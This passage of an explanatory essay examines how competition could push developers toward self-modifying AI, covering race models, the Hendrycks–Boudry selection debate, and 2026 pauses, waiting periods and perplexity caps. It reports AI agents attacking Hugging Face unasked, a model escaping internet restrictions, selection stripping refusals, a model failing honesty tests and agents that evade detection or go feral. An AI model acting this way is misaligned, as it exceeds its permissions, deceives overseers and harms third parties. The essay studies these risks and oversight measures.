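Neither set of rules would cover most of the agents in the experiments above, since a general coding assistant is usually neither a medical device nor a high-risk system. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also applied separate duties to developers of general-purpose models, but its provisions on continued learning are part of the rules for high-risk systems.

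Those rules don't apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act doesn't specify whether a change that the system makes to itself would count.

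## Why competition could favour systems that change themselves

Developers can reduce the risks of self-modification by limiting what a system may change and by testing every new version. Both precautions take time. A company that expects its rivals to skip them may skip them too, even if it would prefer that every company took them. Researchers use the term "race dynamics" for this pressure to give up caution for speed.

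### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the pressure with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = c − s

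The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In one example, two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. But if one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point. Its AI then has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so the added risk of disaster is only about half a point. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and the other team has the same reason to do it.

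As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because it ends in disaster more often. For n teams, the gain and the cost balance at:

s = µ/(e × n)

(If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) Here s is 1/2, so half of all races end in disaster. Neither team is more likely to win than before, and the expected value of the race to each falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Yet neither team can raise its expected value by becoming safer on its own.

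The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, all with µ = 1. It gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility raises the risk because it makes losing worse for each team. Extra teams raise it here because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. But when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team with no need to cut corners.

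Knowledge has a less obvious effect, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. If it leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level above 0.3, the second team can overtake it by dropping all precautions. The capabilities of two random teams differ by a third of a unit on average, which gives the 67% risk in the table.

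These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model assumes that a disaster affects every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In another model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developers that ignore safety, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful. Many failures of self-modifying systems would be of this kind. For example, a company whose customer-service agent learns to hand out refunds loses its own money. A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the first model, objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all.

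In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, teams also choose only once and never see a rival slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop. If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% but carries a 2% chance of ending everyone's profits for good, the firm carries on whatever its rival does. If the month would add only 1%, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, the race never goes past the point where the percentage gain in profits equals the chance of disaster. If the firms are slow to find out, both may race until disaster strikes. So although knowing how strong a rival is can make a race more dangerous, knowing that it has stopped can help end the race.

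*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about races in which coming first brings a large advantage. In its model, players deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because holding back doesn't protect a player from a disaster that a rival causes.

### How self-modification could help a company win

Self-modification can raise a team's score by making the team more capable or by saving the time it would have spent on checks. This could happen through research, products or weaker review.

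Systems that change themselves could gain a competitive advantage most directly by speeding up research. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, explains that research speeds up as AI does more of it because AI works much faster than people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more cautious in the same article. He says people have used models for years to write code for the next generation, and that attempts to have models train new ones have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

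A product that learns from each user is also harder to leave. Someone who has spent a year correcting an assistant's mistakes loses that work by switching to a competitor, so a rival with a fixed product would have to be much better to win that customer. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects people to fine-tune general models for their own needs. He also warns that, after release, systems that adapt by themselves could go through thousands of unsupervised changes per hour and acquire behaviour that no earlier test covered.

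Reducing human review saves time and is easy to justify. Hendrycks predicts that people will check AI systems carefully at first, then stop after months or years in which nothing needed correcting.

If an agent takes a day to write and test a change to itself, and a person then takes another day to review it, dropping the review would double the number of changes from about 182 a year to 365. If one change in 200 is harmful and the reviewer catches every harmful one, there is a 40% chance that a year of reviews will find nothing, and the reviewer would then look like an unnecessary expense. Without the review, though, there is an 84% chance that the system will accept at least one harmful change in a year.

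### What a six-month pause costs

Self-improvement may also make pausing a greater disadvantage, because the advantage from each improvement can compound. If two developers start out equally capable and one pauses for six months, the other can use each improvement to help make the next, so its lead may grow faster the longer the pause lasts.

If two developers start with one unit of capability and one of them pauses for six months, the effect of the pause depends on how capability grows. If it grows by one unit a year, the developer that kept going reaches 3 after two years and the one that paused reaches 2.5. The gap will still be half a unit in ten years. If capability instead doubles every six months, the first developer doubles four times in two years and reaches 16, while the one that paused doubles three times and reaches 8. A year later they are at 64 and 32, so the gap has grown from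 8 units to 32.

The capability gap differs greatly between the two kinds of growth, but in both, the developer that paused reaches any given level exactly six months after its rival.

Compounding therefore strengthens the case for racing when a company's power depends on how far ahead its system is at a given moment. For example, a system at 16 might break through computer defences that would stop a system at 8. If the first company to reach some threshold takes the whole market, being six months late is just as bad under steady growth as under compounding growth. If customers only have to wait half a year longer for a good product, the delay may be tolerable under either kind of growth.

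The figures also depend on the scale. On a scale that adds one point for each doubling, the two developers stand at 4 and 3 after two years, and the gap stays at one point. Someone who argues that a pause would be disastrous has to show what the extra capability would let the leader do, because we can't infer that from the number alone.

A developer that gave up self-modification for good would fall much further behind than one that paused. Suppose it doubles its capability every year, while a rival that starts at the same level and uses self-modification doubles every six months. After two years, they have 4 and 16 times their starting capability. The slower developer needs another two years to reach 16, and its lag keeps growing. This is a better argument for lasting competitive pressure, but it assumes that the faster growth continues, and growth may slow as the easy improvements run out.

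### Do the least restrained systems spread?

Hendrycks thinks competition could change AI systems in ways that no company intends. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

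Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and companies that want results will copy it. He calls traits that help a system spread at people's expense "selfish", without implying that the system wants anything.

A small advantage is enough for the less restrained agent to become more common than the law-abiding one. Suppose companies run 90 copies of the law-abiding agent and 10 of the less restrained one. In each round, they increase the number of less restrained copies by 10% and keep the number of law-abiding copies the same. After 23 rounds, about half of all the agents are less restrained, and after 50 rounds, 93% are.

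Self-modification could make each round much shorter, since building a new model takes months and an agent can rewrite one of its tools in minutes. It also affects what passes from one round to the next. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could inherit traits their predecessors acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, classes an AI's behaviour as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AI that is harder for them to understand, because this reduces human control.

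In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI development to domestication. Dogs also meet the conditions, and breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce. People likewise choose which AI systems to develop, copy and release, and Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for power.

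In the example above, whether the less restrained agents spread depends on how many of them customers or regulators find and withdraw in each round. If 15% are withdrawn, their number is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935 each round, and they gradually die out. If 5% are withdrawn, the factor is 1.045 and they continue to spread. The break-even point is about 9%.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that a system able to redesign itself would plan its changes, so its evolution wouldn't be blind. That is a fair objection to the comparison with nature, but a system could still plan changes that protect the wrong goal. They acknowledge that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI for its lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control. In Quillette's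 *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things.

The misevolution experiments support part of each side's case. People controlled the whole selection process in the AFlow experiment, yet selecting only for coding removed most of the agent's refusals. Human control evidently protects only the traits people select for. But the agent hadn't begun to preserve itself or seek power, so the result is evidence that selection can erode safeguards, not that it produces the drives Hendrycks fears.

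Biologists and AI researchers took up the dispute in 2026. *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, a paper abstract by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reprinted in The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the breeder scenario because people wrote the program that scores agents and picks parents. An agent that earned money and paid for servers to run copies of itself would be much closer to the ecosystem scenario.

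Boudry replied that the three researchers had overstated how close such an ecosystem is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators can't yet use the distinction because nobody has defined measurable thresholds for it. Such thresholds would help settle the argument over timing, since both sides already agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous.

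### Commercial reasons to keep a system fixed

Competition can also discourage self-modification. Many customers want a product that behaves the same way next month as it does today. A bank that has spent weeks checking how a model writes letters to borrowers would have to repeat those checks every time the model changed itself. A developer that had promised a certain standard of accuracy or safety would have to retest the model too. A self-changing product could lose such customers to a fixed one that is slightly less capable.

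Storing separate weights for each user is also expensive. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes if each weight needs two bytes, so separate copies for a million users would take up about 54 million gigabytes. Adapters a thousandth of the size would cut this to 54,000 gigabytes.

Besides needing more storage, separate models cost more to run. A chip that serves 100 people with one shared model can load each weight once and use it for all 100 answers, but with 100 different models it has to load 100 sets of weights. Saved notes avoid this problem because they don't change the shared weights. Companies therefore have a financial reason to use memory and small adapters rather than a fully separate model for everyone. However, the misevolution experiments showed that a change to memory can be as harmful as a change to weights.

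Quick copying reduces the reward for coming first. If the developer that paused in the earlier example can copy its rival's methods after two months, it reaches about 12.7 after two years instead of 8. Boudry and Friederich note that technology companies often borrow ideas from competitors, especially when some of them publish their models. But copying can also spread a dangerous design, and some advantages are hard to copy. A rival that imitates the way an assistant learns still can't easily obtain what the assistant has learned about its users.

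Customers may also reward safety directly. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which compete fiercely but have become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and accidents are costly. Security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements and contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

The comparison only partly fits AI. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a far wider range of uses than an aircraft and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. AI failures can also be harder to see. Plane crashes are widely reported, but few customers would notice if an assistant became more willing to help someone else write malware. Market pressure is likely to work better against faults that annoy or endanger the paying customer than against faults that harm other people.

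### Can talk of a race start one?

Some critics worry that describing AI development as a race encourages companies and governments to behave as if they were in one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the case for racing assumes some other actor is already racing or is likely to start. If each side believes this because of the other's warnings about a race, the belief can lead both to race and so become true.

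Whether talk has this power depends on what each company stands to gain. Suppose stopping is worth 10 to a company if its rival also stops, but only 2 if the rival carries on. Racing is worth 9 if the rival stops and 4 if both race. Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will stop. Stopping is the better choice if:

10p + 2(1 − p) > 9p + 4(1 − p)

This is true when p is above two thirds, so a speech that lowered p from 70% to 60% would make the company race. Fudenberg and Koh find something similar in a more detailed model. When firms have little trust in each other, they always race to disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever, and either outcome is stable because each firm is responding sensibly to what it expects of the other.

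But if racing alone is worth 12 instead of 9, racing is better by 2 points whatever the value of p. Only a change in the rewards would then change the company's decision, for example through liability for harm or an agreement that rivals can enforce. The main reply to the objection is therefore that using a kinder word than "race" doesn't remove the financial incentive, and that people have to describe the incentive before they can change it.

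Some evidence suggests that AI companies are in the first situation. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could also lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

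Statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei are easy to make, however, and rivals may not believe them. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, although it says Anthropic's leaders seem sincere. A company's actions would be better evidence if slowing down meant giving something up and rivals could check whether it had slowed down.

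## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development and paused some of their own work. Their actions are a rough test of whether competition pushes developers to automate their research. If that pressure is strong, companies should be more willing to delay a release than to stop using their best models to build the next ones.

### Signs of competitive pressure

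In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, the leading team in Armstrong and his co-authors' race model can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

Anthropic told investors something similar in October, in the filing for its share sale. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, quotes the filing's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

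OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while Google has been vaguer. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemical news post, quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". It adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

These facts show that rivals have similar aims, but not that they are influencing each other. A company with no competitors would also want faster and cheaper research. The February policy is better evidence of competitive pressure than the targets are, because it makes a competitor's position a reason to continue.

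### What each pause covered

In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity and, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

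Several pauses followed at both companies. Axios reported the first at OpenAI in August, and Anthropic described its own summer pause in a post on 31 August.

| Company and time | What stopped | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Ended after two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
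| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Ended on 1 October, with no internet access during training |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Lasted several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Continues until January at the earliest |
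| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models (those that lead the field) | Continues until the company is better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence that an AI company can stop despite competition. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and an agent needs tools to run experiments, so if OpenAI did what it said, its best models briefly couldn't work on their successors.

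OpenAI's pause followed an incident in which a model got past restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September and NDTV to 2 September. If the later date is right, the pause lasted 11 days at most. OpenAI was also repairing a security fault, so the episode doesn't show that it would stop for months to slow down research.

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2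 Astra was the company's first public model with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily slow research. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, says that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company that does this can still use the unreleased model to help build the next one.

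Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, which makes the delay more telling. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, a model's first long training run, from November to January and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. The company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

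Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But small-scale research continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News, so Anthropic could keep looking for better training methods. The company also kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, according to Tech Trenches.

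Companies can evidently pause for a few weeks despite competition, even when the pause is costly. But only OpenAI's short pause in September clearly stopped a company's best models from doing research. This fits the prediction that companies will delay releases before they give up automated research, though a few months of behaviour at two companies can't establish it.

### From mandatory tests to a speed limit

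Amodei's proposals became stricter during the year. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he asked for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated research and development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic planned that month to bring governments, researchers and rivals together to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

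By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet.

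He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. Models weren't yet capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers couldn't study those failures in them. Researchers can now study them, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps and doesn't call for a halt to training. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the steps needn't happen strictly in that order, and that some forms of cooperation between companies would need government support because they are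 legally difficult.

The first step has progressed furthest. Anthropic committed to it at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI has announced "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

*Part 2* also sets out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News describes in detail. Developers would have to assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. Government-approved testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The authorities could block training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model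 to help improve the next generation.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period for its own models. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Security and safety research are exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

How much time a waiting period costs depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose it would make the research r times as fast as the old model does. While it waits, the old model carries on, so the delay is:

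delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/r)

(This assumes that the old model can't finish the research before the wait is over.)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 18 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

The wait slows research only a little when a new model is slightly better at research than the last, and more when it is much better, which is when people most need time to study it. The wait also limits how often one generation can help build the next, to at most 26 times a year if it lasts 14 days and four to six times if it lasts 60 to 90 days. Training a large model takes long enough that Anthropic's rule will hardly slow the cycle at present.

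### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI suggested measuring the models instead of the calendar. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The usual form is the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on up to N. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

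Pachocki published OpenAI models' scores for predicting the company's internal code, although this shows competitors where the company stands. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric average probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

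He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing power because it would register efficiency gains that improve pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member, who posts as Tenobrus, pointing out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

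But perplexity misses progress made after pretraining, and Pachocki acknowledges that teaching models to reason step by step made them far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses, using models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

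Companies also use different test data, and nobody knows how low the score can go, since some text is unpredictable. Automated research adds another difficulty, because a developer could stay within the limit while its models took over all the research, then move far past the old limit as soon as it was raised.

Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI's scores had improved much faster in 2026, mostly because of long-term research and investment in computing, and less because of automation. He expects automation to play a larger part, and thinks AI could make many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, probably too fast for alignment research to keep up.

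### Should anyone slow down?

Donald Trump rejected the September proposal because he thinks the country that develops AI fastest will win. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, CBS News reported that he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to Axios, he also said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

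Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not get there first, so the disagreement is largely about the size of the American lead. In *Part 2*, he put it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research and American companies produce two generations a year. A 90-day wait would then set them back 45 days per generation, or about three months a year, which is half of a six-month lead. Someone who expects China to keep up its pace could reasonably think that is too much to lose. Amodei's answer is to slow China as well, by limiting its access to advanced chips and better protecting models against theft.

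Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can hold back a faulty product by itself, but if the danger comes from research that speeds itself up, a company that waits alone may fall behind without reducing that danger.

Others worry more about government regulators than about competition between AI companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut down a company's model. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small firms would be exempt until they become serious competitors.

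Some critics consider the proposals too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can make the risks worse but argues that the industry should not police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. Amodei answered part of this objection in November by asking for laws.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also objects to the strategy behind the laws. Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" because rivals copy its good practices to attract staff. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but thinks Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's own safety standard is "woefully inadequate". Someone who thinks Anthropic's precautions are nearly sufficient will weigh these two effects very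 differently.

The companies themselves now say they favour some kind of limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also write that competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power.

No US law yet imposes a waiting period or a perplexity limit. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may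 pass a bill, though the White House may not welcome it.

### How could a rival tell?

A company that slows down needs to know whether its competitors have done the same, but Anthropic's delay is hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post does accept that Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

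Even a genuine delay might not slow automated research. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips has reserved 60,000 for pretraining, but postpones the run for six weeks and lets its research agents use those chips. Anyone watching the data centre's electricity use would see little change. If the agents find a way to shorten a 150-day training run by 10%, the company recovers 15 of the 42 days it gave up.

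Outsiders could detect this only if they knew which models were doing research, how much computing their experiments used, and whether new methods were going into the next training run. That information is in internal usage logs, job schedules and code, so outsiders need access to the company and can't rely on satellite pictures and release dates. This is the strongest argument for embedded evaluators. Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that these evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims.

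Evaluators would still have to interpret what they found. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, a new model may work on safety but not on making later models more capable. A tool that finds faults in training code could serve both purposes, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. An evaluator could log such cases and ask that the tool not be used for capability research until the wait is over, but only if the rules give evaluators that power.

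Rivals also need to learn the result without learning the company's methods. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests this is hard, since the company redacted much of the evidence behind METR's findings. A short certificate might be enough for a narrow rule. For example, an evaluator could certify that no model less than 60 days old had worked on capability research that month. The certificate would reveal no training methods, but competitors would have to trust the evaluator.

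The certificates would also have to be frequent because a race can continue if firms learn too late that a rival has stopped, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With quarterly reports, a company could wait up to three months while its rival carried on, about twice as long as Anthropic's planned delay.

Nothing of this kind exists between the United States and China. After their leaders met in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each could use it to warn the other when something went wrong, but it wouldn't show how much research either side's models were doing. Amodei wants cooperation on safety alongside continued export controls. Alberto quotes China's *Global Times* as calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Companies in each country would have an obvious reason to refuse evaluators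 from the other.
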